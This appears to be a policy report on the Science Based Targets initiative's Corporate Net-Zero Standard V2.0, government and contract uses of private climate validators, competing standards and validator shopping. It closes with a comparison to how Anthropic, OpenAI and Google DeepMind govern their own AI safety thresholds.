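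From 2035, Category A companies are due to pay for removals equal to 1% of their ongoing emissions, rising in a straight line to 100% by their net-zero year. For a company with a net-zero year of 2050, the share rises by 6.6 percentage points a year and reaches 34% in 2040. If Larch still emitted 4,000 tonnes in 2040, it would have to pay for 1,360 tonnes of removals.

The SBTi labels its removals requirement "illustrative" and will review it in Version 3, which could arrive before 2035, although Slaughter and May describe the requirement as mandatory and the criterion uses the word "shall". For now, the requirement is best read as a warning to companies about what to budget for.

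The rules for net zero itself became stricter during the revision. The second draft required companies to offset only 41% of their remaining emissions at net zero with removals that store carbon for centuries or longer. Although 64% of survey respondents supported this approach, outside lawyers and members of the working groups objected that it would let a company offset carbon dioxide from fossil fuels with short-lived storage, such as trees that might burn. The final standard requires long-lived storage for all remaining emissions of long-lived gases.

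The Board's 2024 proposal failed for carbon credits but partly succeeded for other environmental attribute certificates. V2.0 lets companies count certificates for goods such as low-carbon steel toward their targets when they can't cut emissions directly. Suppose Larch can't get low-carbon aluminum from its own smelter. It may be able to buy certificates from another producer and count them toward a scope 3 target, if it meets the conditions and reports them separately from its own emissions.

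### What became of 1.5°C and the net-zero target

Slaughter and May read V2.0 as removing the wording about limiting warming to 1.5°C, probably because economies and policies around the world are moving away from that path. The SBTi maintains that its approved pathways are in line with 1.5°C by the end of the century. Both are right, because Slaughter and May are describing the text of V2.0 and the SBTi is describing its pathways, which are set out in separate documents.

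In V2.0, the 1.5°C figure appears in the summary of the SBTi's mission and in a definition of countries' climate plans, but not in the criteria for setting targets. Those criteria require targets to follow "eligible" net-zero pathways. The SBTi defines a net-zero pathway as one that reaches net zero by 2050 or earlier, and the definition includes no temperature limit. The 1.5°C limit comes from the SBTi's procedure for developing standards, which requires consistency with pathways that keep warming to that level with little or no overshoot.

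This leaves a gap because two pathways can both reach net zero in 2050 but warm the planet by different amounts. In an earlier calculation, a straight-line path from 2025 to net zero in 2050 exceeded the 1.5°C budget by about 200 billion tonnes. The SBTi could add a slower pathway to its approved list without changing V2.0. Its procedure should prevent that, but a customer would have to read the procedure and the pathway documents to check. Neither of the SBTi's two reports on the revision lists the missing wording as a change or explains it, although they discuss dozens of smaller changes.

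Companies must publish information about their targets, including the method and the pathway, but not a temperature classification. Unless the SBTi's forthcoming rules on claims restore the classification, Shein and H&M could both lose the 1.5°C label that made their targets look alike, with little loss to readers.

The sources also disagree about the net-zero target. Hans and Mooldijk list it as mandatory under V1.3.1 and voluntary under V2.0, while the SBTi says V2.0 continues its earlier approach. They disagree because the SBTi used to have two sets of rules. A company could set only near-term targets under the Near-Term Criteria, or apply under the Corporate Net-Zero Standard, which also required long-term targets. Microsoft took the first route and kept its validated near-term target after it lost its net-zero commitment. V2.0 merges the two sets of rules, as another law firm's summary,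 Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, also notes.

The SBTi has never required a net-zero target from every company, and Hans and Mooldijk's comparison holds only for companies that applied under the net-zero standard. Companies that use the intensity or asset method must now also set a long-term scope 1 target. The main problem now is the standard's name, because a company can meet every requirement of the Corporate Net-Zero Standard without having a net-zero target, and many customers will assume that it has one.

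### Whether V2.0 is weaker

Hans and Mooldijk warn that V2.0 may turn the SBTi into a "mobilisation initiative", which recruits many companies with different levels of ambition, instead of a leadership initiative that rewards the best. Their organisation, NewClimate Institute, had been more positive about the second draft in its *Input for the update of the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2025), where it found significant improvements over both the first draft and V1.3.

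The SBTi defends V2.0 as realistic. In the foreword, the SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, writes that companies set targets in good faith and then ran into suppliers they could not control and technologies that were not yet available. He concludes, "Commitment is not the hardest part. Delivery is." *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (Watson, 2026) likewise presents the new version as a move from ambition to implementation.

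The charge that V2.0 weakens the minimum cut is mostly wrong for scope 3, which makes up most of a typical company's emissions. Suppose a company with 9,000 tonnes of scope 3 emissions in 2025 sets a target in tonnes for 2030. Under V1.3.1, it could cover 67% of those emissions and cut that part by 15%, which saves about 900 tonnes. Under V2.0, it has to cut emissions in a straight line to roughly 10% of their 2025 level by 2050, which means 18% in the first five years. The SBTi estimates that the new coverage rule will include more than 90% of scope 3 emissions on average. At 90%, the company would have to save about 1,460 tonnes. The SBTi also found no scientific pathway to support the 7% intensity method, under which a fast-growing company's emissions could rise, so V2.0 abolishes it.

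For scope 1, the minimum yearly cut is slightly lower than before, but the target must cover all emissions instead of 95% of scopes 1 and 2 combined. The clearest weakening is relative to the second draft, not V1.3.1. Besides hourly matching, the SBTi relaxed the age limit for power plants whose certificates count, from ten years to fifteen. It also now recommends, rather than requires, that companies not use removals a country has already counted toward its own climate plan. It tightened other parts of the draft, for instance by removing an exclusion for very small suppliers that could have become a loophole.

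Hans and Mooldijk have a stronger argument about comparing targets. Two bicycle makers with the same emissions could hold V2.0 targets in tonnes, in shares of suppliers or in certificates for aluminum, and a customer would have no simple way to rank them. Targets under Version 1 will also remain in use for several years. V2.0 lets a company publish one "headline ambition" that combines its scope 3 targets, but when those targets differ in kind, the figure mixes emissions the company will cut with emissions it will only "align".

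The SBTi has too little evidence for its argument about uptake. A looser standard reduces total emissions further only if it attracts enough additional companies. If each company's cut became 20% smaller, the SBTi would need 25% more companies of the same size to achieve the same total cut. The survey answers about deterrence don't show how many companies would stay away or how large they are, and the respondents had an interest in easier rules. Starace himself reports record numbers of submissions in 2024 and 2025, before V2.0 existed. The argument is stronger for the largest companies, since most of the 239 that lost their net-zero commitments had still not set such a target a year later.

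The SBTi will be able to test its case from February 2027, when it will know which methods companies choose and which applicants are new. If it published those counts each year, outsiders could see whether the additional options brought in companies that had stayed away or mainly gave existing members an easier target.

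## Writing a private validator into law and procurement

Joining is voluntary, so the SBTi has to worry about how many companies a stricter standard would drive away. In November 2022 the US government proposed removing most of that choice for its largest suppliers. They would have needed an SBTi-validated target to be sure of remaining eligible for federal contracts. The government dropped the proposal in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether a government may rely on a private validator in this way.

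### The US contractor proposal

In May 2021, President Biden ordered procurement officials to consider such a requirement. The Department of Defense, the General Services Administration and NASA, which jointly write the federal purchasing rules, published their draft in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2022). The draft grouped suppliers by how much federal contract money had been committed to them in the previous year.

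| | Significant contractors | Major contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contract money | $7.5 million to $50 million | Over $50 million |
| Number in 2021 | 4,413 | 1,353 |
| Duty from one year after the final rule | Report scope 1 and 2 emissions | Report scope 1 and 2 emissions |
| Further duty from two years after | None | Publish a climate disclosure through CDP's questionnaire, including scope 3, and hold a target that the SBTi validated in the last five years |

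Universities, tribal companies, and state and local governments were exempt from all of this. Small businesses and nonprofits were exempt only from the last row. At most 964 companies therefore needed a target. Major contractors as a group received 64% of federal contract spending.

The official awarding a contract would have had to presume that a company without a validated target was "nonresponsible", which in procurement law means unfit to receive a contract. The agencies had considered an outright ban and rejected it. The official could have set the presumption aside only after finding that the failure was beyond the company's control, that the company had made substantial efforts to comply, and that it had publicly promised to comply within a year. Senior officials could also have granted waivers for national security, emergencies and other essential purposes.

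The agencies estimated that a company with no experience of climate reporting would spend about $460,000 in the first year. The SBTi's fee, then $9,500 every five years, was about 2% of that. On the agencies' count of 793 separate submissions, the rule would have brought the SBTi about $7.5 million every five years, roughly what SBTi Services earned from fees in the second half of 2024.

### Objections to naming one body

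The White House had told the rule-writers in a memorandum to draw on the SBTi's criteria "or equivalents". The draft rule accepted no equivalent, although it invited comments on alternatives. In a March 2023 letter reported by Defense Daily, Republican leaders of the House science committee asked why agencies could not validate their own contractors' targets. The House Science Committee (2023) then held a hearing on what it called a non-competitive selection and on the conflicts of interest it saw in choosing a single organization. According to a later House Science Committee letter, two of the committee's Democrats also asked the White House's environmental council to correct the record, because council staff had repeatedly understated the council's part in the rule.

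The choice was careless in at least one respect, because the draft gave a role in federal contracting to a body that was not yet a legal entity. In November 2022 the SBTi was still a joint project of its partners, and it did not incorporate until June 2023. Contractors would also have depended on CDP twice, since CDP ran the questionnaire and was a founding partner of the SBTi.

The most practical objection came from the oil industry. Stewart (2023), writing for the American Petroleum Institute, pointed out that the SBTi did not validate oil and gas companies at all, so none of the large ones could comply. The SBTi, a private charity, had postponed the difficult standard for that sector. An oil company could easily have shown that this was beyond its control, and it could probably have shown effort by publishing its emissions, but it could not honestly have promised to hold a validated target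 within a year. The Department of Defense buys a lot of jet fuel, so military supply would have depended on waivers, and Stewart noted that the draft set out no procedure for granting them.

Stewart also objected that a company could not appeal an SBTi rejection during the contract process, and might not learn that an official had found it nonresponsible until after it lost the contract. These objections are strong. Her claim that the SBTi had a conflict of interest because it would both set and validate targets was weaker, since companies write their own targets.

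### Whether a government may delegate this much

US courts do not allow Congress or an agency to give regulatory power to private parties, but they do allow private parties to assist an agency that stays in charge. *A Bar Too High* (Killion, 2023), testimony to Congress by a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, describes two examples. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the rest of their region. Congress then limited boards of producers to proposing prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change, and the Court upheld the new version. In horse racing, an appeals court struck down a law under which a private authority wrote the safety rules and the Federal Trade Commission had little power over them. Congress gave the commission power to change the rules, and another appeals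 court upheld the arrangement in 2023.

Killion found arguments on both sides about the SBTi's role. A federal official would still have made the final decision on each contract, weighing the target among other factors, and no company has to sell to the government. But the SBTi would have applied its own criteria and procedures without agency supervision, and its refusal would have created the presumption against a company. Killion saw a potentially new question in how heavily an official may rely on a private body's decision before that body is in effect the one deciding.

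In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the use of a private company to administer a federal telephone subsidy, because the regulator kept the final say. The ruling probably supports using a private validator that only applies rules, but it gives less support for one that also writes them, as the draft let the SBTi do.

When a federal regulation incorporates an outside document, it normally fixes the edition. The draft US rule did this for one set of disclosure recommendations but not for the SBTi's criteria. In April 2026 the SBTi, a charity, loosened its formula for recent base years. If the rule had been in force, that change would have relaxed a federal requirement by up to half without any federal agency's agreement.

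Supporters defended the government's right to choose its suppliers. State Attorneys General (2023) from California, Massachusetts, the District of Columbia and elsewhere argued that presidents had long used purchasing rules to pursue wider aims, such as preventing discrimination by contractors, and that the government would be managing risks in its own supply chain. Public Citizen and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2023) also welcomed the rule. These are good arguments for asking contractors to have targets, but not for choosing a particular charity to judge those targets.

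The agencies received more than 38,000 comments. A week before the administration left office, they withdrew the proposal in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) because they had run out of time and because industry practice and other countries' rules were changing. They did not answer the objection about delegation, so a future government that tried again would face the same uncertainty.

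### Lighter links in Europe and Britain

European and British legislators have asked companies for less and have left them free to choose a validator or do without one.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive relies on disclosure. Under the climate reporting standard that the European Commission adopted in 2023, a company with emissions targets has to state whether they are science-based and compatible with 1.5°C, which method it used, and whether an outside party has assured them. The company can cite the SBTi, another body or its own calculations, or answer no. The law requires a true answer but leaves the ambition of the target to the company. Amendments adopted in February 2026 limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, so Larch is exempt. The SBTi's V2.0 defines larger companies by almost the same two figures, but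 a company only has to reach one of them.

An SBTi approval may become less useful for answering the EU's question, because V2.0's criteria no longer mention 1.5°C. A company that cites a V2.0 target would have to point to the pathway behind it. The Commission has also been simplifying the reporting standards, which could change the question.

A second EU law, the 2024 due diligence directive, went further by obliging very large companies to adopt and carry out a transition plan, using best efforts to make their business compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The February 2026 amendments deleted that duty before it applied to any company.

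Britain has a procurement rule like the American draft, but without the validator. Under Procurement Policy Note 006, which replaced a similar 2021 note, a company bidding for a central government contract worth more than £5 million a year must publish a carbon reduction plan. The plan must commit the company to net zero by 2050 for its UK operations and report its scope 1 and 2 emissions and five categories of scope 3. The buyer checks that the plan contains these things and can exclude a bidder whose plan does not, but no one judges whether the cuts are fast enough. The five categories cover transport, waste, business travel and commuting but leave out purchased goods, so Larch's plan would not have to mention the aluminum in its frames.

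European consumer law comes closest to requiring a validator. Member states have had to apply Directive 2024/825 since 27 September 2026. It bars companies from advertising future environmental performance to consumers unless they have a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert regularly checks the plan and makes the findings available. If Larch advertised its 42% cut, an SBTi approval under V1.3.1 would probably not be enough, because nobody reviews Larch's progress. V2.0's assessment every five years may not count as regular either.

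The same directive bans sustainability labels unless they come from a public authority or are based on a certification scheme in which a third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the company, monitors compliance. Courts have not settled whether an SBTi badge in consumer advertising is such a label. If it is, the SBTi's outright ownership of SBTi Services is an obvious weakness. V2.0 refers to validation bodies that the SBTi recognizes, wording that would allow the SBTi to bring in outside firms.

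The EU came close to a stricter system with its proposed Green Claims Directive, which would have required companies to have officially accredited verifiers check their environmental claims in advance. The Commission announced in June 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and negotiations stopped.

### Supplier contracts and loans

A private contract can make validation compulsory without legislation. The Federal Register notice acknowledged that many US companies already used these climate standards because their customers and investors demanded it. The SBTi's own rules encourage such demands, since V1.3.1 lets a company meet its scope 3 requirement through its suppliers' targets. The drug maker AstraZeneca, for example, committed that suppliers accounting for 95% of its spending on goods and services would have science-based targets by 2025.

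Suppose a retailer with a target of this kind adds a clause to its contract with Larch, requiring Larch to have a validated target by 2028. If SBTi Services rejects Larch's target, the retailer may cancel its orders. Larch has less protection than a US contractor would have had, because the retailer does not have to consider Larch's excuses or give it another year unless the contract says so. A careful clause would specify which version of the standard applies, how long Larch has to correct a rejected target, and what happens if the SBTi stops accepting companies in Larch's sector.

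Lenders tend to use a different trigger. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate changes slightly depending on whether the borrower meets agreed targets. A change of 0.05 percentage points on a €10 million loan would cost Larch €5,000 a year, far less than losing a large customer. But these loans usually depend on results, and lenders normally require an outside check of the figures every year, which the SBTi has never done. Some bonds have similar terms. The Italian power company Enel promised investors that it would cut its direct emissions to 148 grams per kilowatt-hour by 2023. It reached only 160, so it had to pay a quarter of a percentage point more interest on the bonds concerned, a more automatic penalty than most companies face for missing a climate target.

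A supplier clause that requires only an approval gives Larch a reason to get approved, but not to reduce its emissions as a loan tied to them would. Customers could copy the lenders by requiring both approval and lower emissions, though the yearly check might cost a small supplier more than the contract is worth.

### The state attorneys general

After the federal rule failed, Republican state officials began to investigate the SBTi itself. On 28 July 2025 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced subpoenas to the SBTi and CDP. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Climate Cartel* alleges that they may have coerced companies into disclosing proprietary data and paying for access. Mintz's *Florida AG Announces Investigation into Climate Nonprofits for Alleged Violations* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds a complaint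 about charging companies to report their data while selling them services. Trellis' *Florida attorney general subpoenas CDP and SBTi* (2025) reports that the investigation also covers whether the two bodies misrepresented how objective their data are.

Some of Uthmeier's complaint fits CDP, which scores companies, better than the SBTi, which only approves or rejects targets. But a year after the subpoena, SBTi Services began selling readiness assessments to companies it would later judge, so his objection to selling services has more support now than when he made it.

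On 8 August 2025 the attorneys general of 23 states sent the SBTi a letter of their own, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025). Iowa's Brenna Bird led the group. PYMNTS's *23 State AGs Probe Climate Group Over Antitrust Concerns* (2025) reports that the letter focused on the SBTi's new standard for financial institutions, under which an oil company counts as in transition only if it has stopped expanding. Bird argued that banks and insurers appear to have "banded together" through the SBTi to cut off the oil and gas industry, Townhall reports. According to The Daily Wire, the states asked the SBTi to provide, by 8 September, its communications with members about how they would meet their commitments, records of how it had developed its goals for financial institutions, and information on its funding.

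Antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors, and a bank that decides alone to follow a published standard has not made one. The states would have to show that the banks coordinated, which is why they asked for communications. Private standard-setting is still not exempt from antitrust law. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel conduit had packed a private association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. The Court ruled that a plastic conduit maker could hold the ringleader liable. A standard-setter's best protection is a procedure that lets competitors advise but not vote. The SBTi's written rules set out such a procedure, and its published minutes are evidence that it follows them.

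It is unclear how the SBTi answered the states, whether it handed over the documents, or whether either investigation is still open. In September 2025, Crowell & Moring still described enforcement as a possibility and warned that it could also affect companies that adopt targets. The SBTi has become more cautious about legal risk in general, which was one reason it dropped the public net-zero pledge from V2.0.

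An AI validator would be more exposed to this theory than the SBTi. Coordination would be much easier to prove among five competing companies that agreed through a common body to hold back certain models than among thousands of companies with separate emissions targets. A legislature could remove most of this risk by authorizing the arrangement in law.

### Naming, accrediting or copying

A legislator who wants to use a private validator has three main options, which give away different powers.

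| | Name one body | Accredit any qualified body | Copy the criteria into law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The private body | The government, or the private body if the law lets it | The government, starting from a private text |
| Who judges each company | The private body | Any accredited body the company chooses | A public agency |
| Remedy for a wrong decision | Whatever the private body offers | Appeal to the body, then a complaint to the accreditor | Appeal to the agency, then to a court |
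| Remedy for a bad validator | Change the law | Suspend its accreditation | Replace officials |
| Main weakness | Its mistakes become public policy | Companies may choose the most lenient | Slow to update, and the agency needs its own experts |

Naming a body is the quickest option and gives every company the same judge, but it is the worst for accountability. Officials who chose the SBTi could have blamed it for an unpopular decision, and the SBTi answers to its trustees and donors, not to American voters. The Board's carbon credit statement of April 2024 would have caused alarm in Washington as well as among the SBTi's staff.

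Accreditation has a long record in product safety. Killion gives the example of children's products in the United States, which manufacturers must send to a laboratory accredited by the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The laboratory tests them against the commission's rules. The private laboratory does the technical work, while the commission remains responsible for the standard and for the quality of the laboratories. But the commission has to know enough to recognize a bad laboratory, and its rules cover things a laboratory can measure, such as the amount of lead in paint.

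Copying the criteria into law makes elected officials and agencies responsible for every number in them. It also locks in the text, which protects companies from sudden changes but preserves errors. A law that had copied V1.2 would still contain the formula for late base years that the SBTi has since abandoned as unrealistic.

Combining the last two seems best for most purposes. The government would adopt a dated edition of a private standard, let accredited bodies judge companies against it, and hear appeals itself. Under this system, the SBTi's April 2026 change would have applied to US contractors only after an agency had considered and adopted it. The agency would also have had to decide for itself whether to exclude oil companies, and to defend that decision in public.

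Accreditation would be worth writing into law even if only one body qualified at first, as may well happen in AI. The agency could suspend that body for poor work, or accredit a second one, without new legislation.

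## Competing standards and the choice of a lenient one

When a law accredits several validators, a company can look for the most lenient one. Companies with climate targets already have a similar choice, because the SBTi has rivals and no law requires a company to use any of them.

### What the alternatives require

The Accelerate Climate Transition initiative (ACT), which CDP and the French environment agency ADEME founded in 2015, scores a company's whole transition instead of approving a target. According to ACT Initiative's *Frequently asked questions*, a company receives a performance score from 0 to 20, a letter from E to A for the overall picture, and a plus, minus or equals sign for the direction it is likely to take. There is no pass mark. *ACT Framework* (Souaid, Hurtado-Verazaín and colleagues, 2024) requires a company to have complete emissions inventories for five years and a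 transition plan before it is assessed. ACT also has a method for oil and gas companies, which the SBTi lacks. ACT Initiative's *ACT Core* describes a short version of the assessment that uses public data, so a company doesn't have to volunteer.

Amazon launched The Climate Pledge in 2019 with the campaign group Global Optimism. Signatories promise to reach net zero by 2040, ten years before the SBTi's latest date. RECCESSARY describes the pledge as a voluntary commitment rather than a formal standard. The pledge sets no cap on carbon offsets and accepts a broader range of credits than the SBTi does. Amazon had been promoting its own pledge for four years when the SBTi labeled the company "commitment removed" in 2023.

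The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are 170 national standards bodies, is writing a net-zero standard called ISO 14060. Voting on the draft closed on 10 September 2026, according to *Net zero aligned organizations* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards body, ISS. The text could still change before publication.

The draft, ISO's *Net zero aligned organizations* (2026), is stricter than the SBTi's V2.0 on direct emissions. A company has to keep its cumulative scope 1 emissions within a budget based on a pathway that starts in 2020, much like the budget method that the SBTi proposed and dropped. But the draft is looser about who checks a company's claims. The claims must be validated or verified, but the company may do this itself, ask a business partner such as a customer, or hire an independent body, as long as it discloses which. ISO (2026)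 launched the draft as an "independently verifiable" standard, which is accurate because an outsider could check a company against it, but the draft doesn't require an outside check.

ISO's draft also limits how badly a company may miss its targets, and the SBTi has yet to publish such a limit. A company can keep its claim to be making progress if its scope 2 and 3 emissions are no more than 25% above target and it returns to its pathway within three years. In the draft's example, a company promises to cut scope 3 emissions from 150 million tonnes to 120 million and reaches 142 million. It keeps the claim because it is only 18% above its target, although it has made just 27% of the promised cut. Because ISO measures the miss against the target level rather than the promised cut, a company that promised a 20% cut could keep its claim after cutting almost nothing. It would still have to show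 that it had carried out its transition plan, unless outside factors prevented it, and pay for climate projects to address the excess, for example through carbon credits.

Many companies use none of these schemes and publish targets on their own authority. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* reports that 14.2% of listed companies have SBTi-validated targets, while nearly 30% have declared net-zero ambitions. So at least about half of the companies with net-zero ambitions must lack a validated target. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford reports that only 90 of 1,245 company net-zero targets (7%) met Net Zero Tracker's minimum integrity criteria, though that was twice as many as a year earlier.

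| | Scope 3 | Carbon credits | Outside review | Progress checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBTi V2.0 | Targets required for larger companies | Don't count toward targets | SBTi Services | Every five years, no minimum yet |
| ACT | Included where significant for the sector | Left out of the numerical indicators | An assessor gives a score | Past emissions are part of the score |
| The Climate Pledge | No percentage rule | Allowed without a cap | None required | The company's own reports |
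| ISO draft | All of it by the net-zero date; "significant" emissions before then, by thresholds the company sets | Don't count as progress, but can help after a miss | Optional | Every five years, with the 25% limit |
| Own statement | The company decides | The company decides | None | None |

### What companies did after losing SBTi recognition

The best evidence on whether companies move to weaker schemes comes from the 239 that lost their net-zero commitments in March 2024. Carrefour is the only one known to have named another assessor. It told Trellis that it had received validation through ACT, but ACT gives scores, so the validation means little to a customer who doesn't know Carrefour's score. RECCESSARY adds that Carrefour's net-zero commitment might fail the SBTi's review because it leaves out scope 3 emissions, which for a supermarket include those from producing nearly everything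 it sells.

Unilever relied on its own statement that it follows the definition of net zero used by the UN's climate panel. That definition differs from the SBTi's, but Unilever didn't explain how. Its net-zero date of 2039 is eleven years earlier than the SBTi requires, though an earlier date doesn't necessarily make the target stricter if the definition is looser.

Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble all belong to The Climate Pledge. Microsoft and Unilever signed it in 2020, more than three years before the removals, so they didn't join it as an easier replacement.

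Other companies stayed with the SBTi but were late. Kraft Heinz, which had promised a target by 2023, told Just Food that it was still working with the SBTi. The snack maker Kellanova, one of the first companies to set science-based targets in 2015, was still waiting for approval of its new ones.

The totals don't suggest that companies are leaving in large numbers either. The share of listed companies with validated targets rose from 9.3% in 2024 to 14.2% in 2025, according to DevelopmentAid, and Trellis' *11,000 and counting* (2025) reports that the number of pledges by Chinese companies tripled in 18 months, to 450. But growth among smaller companies could hide departures among the largest. Companies that lost recognition seem most often to have gone without any outside standard, at least while they waited for V2.0.

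Self-set targets can be strict, but they vary widely. In 2024, NewClimate Institute's *Slow improvement in companies’ climate targets threatened by potential new offsetting loophole* found that a group of companies including Duke Energy and Walmart, one of the 239, had committed to cut only 5 to 20% of their full footprints by 2030. Companies in the same sectors, such as Mars and H&M, had committed to cuts of 50 to 64%.

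### Leniency, cost and fit

A company may leave a strict validator for reasons other than leniency. Cost is unlikely to explain Carrefour's choice, because even the SBTi's highest fee would be trivial for it. ACT also requires five years of inventories, while the SBTi starts from one base year. Cost matters more for a company whose customers have different demands. In Sustainability Online's *Sergio Mujica, ISO, on the role of standards in driving commitments* (2026), ISO's secretary general admits that the solutions of different standard-setters are "not necessarily fully interoperable or compatible", so a company may have to do much of the work twice.

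Fit is a good explanation for why an oil producer goes to ACT, since the SBTi would turn it away. Fit may also explain some of the waiting, because a company with no pathway for its sector gains little by applying early.

An outsider can check for leniency by testing a company's current target against the criteria of the standard it left. If the target would pass, the company more likely left because of cost or fit. Carrefour's commitment would probably fail. Unilever's can't be tested without the details of its definition, which is a reason for caution. The test shows what a company gained by leaving, but not what its managers intended.

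### A model of choosing a certifier

Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyzed this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. In their model, the owner of an idea or product chooses among certifiers that differ in how much they favor the owner over the users. The chosen certifier studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, and the users then decide whether to adopt it. The owner prefers the most sympathetic certifier whose endorsement still persuades the users.

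Suppose climate plans have quality scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and neither Larch nor its customers know the score of Larch's plan in advance. A validator with a bar of 40 approves plans that score 40 or more, so approved plans average 70. Larch's customers buy only if approved plans average at least 70, so Larch chooses this validator, which gives it a 60% chance of approval. A lower bar would raise its chance of approval but lose its customers. Companies with better reputations than Larch need to prove less.

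| Reputation | Average score customers want | Lowest bar that persuades them | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80 | 60 | 40% |
| Neutral (Larch) | 70 | 40 | 60% |
| Good | 60 | 20 | 80% |
| Very good | 50 | No validator needed | – |

Companies that customers already trust can use a lenient validator or none, while those that customers distrust need a strict one. This is consistent with Shein obtaining the SBTi's approval while Microsoft and Unilever do without it for their net-zero goals, although three companies are too few to confirm the theory.

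Now suppose there is only one validator, with a bar of 60. Larch has to use it and has a 40% chance of approval. If a rival opens with a bar of 40, Larch moves there, and the average score behind its badge falls from 80 to 70. If a third validator opens with a bar of 20, companies with good reputations move to it, but Larch stays with the second unless it can offer its customers a concession worth another 10 points, such as publishing its suppliers' emissions. Competition therefore lowers the bar only to the level that customers will accept.

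That result assumes that customers know how strict each validator is. If they notice only the word "validated", Larch will choose the bar of 20 and its customers will get an average of 60 without realizing it. Once they find out, they may distrust every badge, including the strictest validator's. The model also ignores any premium that customers or investors might pay when a company passes a harder test. A large enough premium might lead Larch to prefer the toughest validator, but studies of share prices have found mixed evidence of any premium for SBTi approval.

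Lerner and Tirole find that regulating the choice of certifier cannot improve matters when users find a standard only mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when they find it attractive. In their model, users bear the consequences of a bad endorsement. But most of the people harmed by Larch's emissions will never buy one of its bicycles, so the quality its customers accept may be far too low to protect the climate. A dangerous AI model could likewise harm people who are not its customers. In such cases, the argument for letting companies choose their certifier is much weaker.

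### Two SBTi versions open at once

A company can also choose between standards within the SBTi. According to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*, companies can submit targets under either V1.3.1 or V2.0 from early 2027 until 31 January 2028. The SBTi encourages companies applying in 2026 to use V1.3.1 and points out its advantages, such as a single target for scopes 1 and 2 combined.

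Neither version is easier for every company. V1.3.1 would be easier for Larch, because the minimum cut in scope 3 emissions is smaller and Larch would not need assurance of its base-year data. If Larch's parent were in Brazil, V2.0 would be easier, because Larch would be a Category B company and could leave out scope 3, which V1.3.1 would still require it to cover.

Some overlap between versions is reasonable because companies prepare targets months in advance and SBTi Services has to build new forms. But an approval under V1.3.1 in January 2028 could stand until the five-year review in early 2033. The SBTi could reduce the advantage of using the older version by making late V1.3.1 approvals expire sooner and by showing the version beside each target on the dashboard.

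Companies will still have a choice after V1.3.1 closes, because V2.0 offers several types of target. Hans (2026), in *The new SBTi Net Zero Standard raises the floor*, suggests using the coming update of the SBTi's sector standards to set more specific criteria, which would narrow the choice where companies are most alike.

### The prospect of several recognized validators

V2.0 refers to "an SBTi-recognized validation body," which leaves room for several validators, but so far the SBTi doesn't appear to have recognized any besides its subsidiary, SBTi Services. On its V2.0 page, the SBTi tells companies to submit their targets to SBTi Services and names no other validator. It has not explained how another body could qualify, though it may do so in the forthcoming Assurance Manual.

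The Science Based Targets Network, a related organization that writes standards for companies' targets on nature, has already tried outside validation. Trellis reports that the network gave the work to the Accountability Accelerator for two to three years and planned to add more validators as demand grew. The two organizations are not fully separate, because both belong to the Global Commons Alliance.

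Several validators could shorten queues and give a rejected company another place to apply. If the SBTi also gave up SBTi Services, its income would no longer depend on its own approvals. But common criteria would not prevent companies from seeking out the most lenient validator, because reviewers would still have to judge matters such as whether an inventory is complete or whether a barrier was outside a company's control. If one validator approved 95% of submissions and another 80%, applicants would soon learn of the difference.

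The SBTi could prevent this by assigning companies to validators at random and charging companies of the same size the same fee, as the Gujarat experiment did with plants and auditors. It could also have a second validator repeat a sample of each validator's decisions. Companies could no longer choose a faster or cheaper validator, but the SBTi could reward speed by sending more work to validators that are both quick and accurate.

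## Who judges AI companies' safety thresholds now

AI companies write their own safety thresholds, decide when a model has crossed one, and can change the wording afterwards. No outside body validates the thresholds. A company with a climate target can look for a lenient validator, but it can't validate the target itself. Outsiders do see far more of the evidence on AI safety thresholds than they did a year ago, and in 2026 a team of them spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying a single threshold.

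### Three frameworks and four powers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. The chief executive and the officer also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with a model. They need approval from the board and the trust only when Anthropic justifies proceeding largely by the dangers that other companies' models already pose. The officer interprets any threshold whose wording is unclear.

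OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, leaves final decisions to the chief executive or a delegate. AiNews reports that the Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, a delay or stronger protections, and that leadership is expected to follow its guidance. A committee of the board can review the decisions. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

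The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model approaches one, internal governance bodies review the company's response. The company may involve outside testers, and it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a level and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
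|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and changing the thresholds | Chief executive and scaling officer propose, board approves | Chief executive or delegate, with the advisory group's recommendation | The company |
| Judging in advance whether they are strict enough | No outsider | No outsider | No outsider |
| Checking conduct, including whether a model has crossed one | Chief executive and scaling officer; outside reviewers comment | Chief executive or delegate; outside tests where feasible | Internal bodies; outside tests optional |
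| Imposing a consequence | The same two people, sometimes with the board and the trust | Chief executive or delegate; the board can overrule | Internal bodies |

The second row is the one the SBTi would fill. Outsiders have made most progress in the third, as commentators without a vote.

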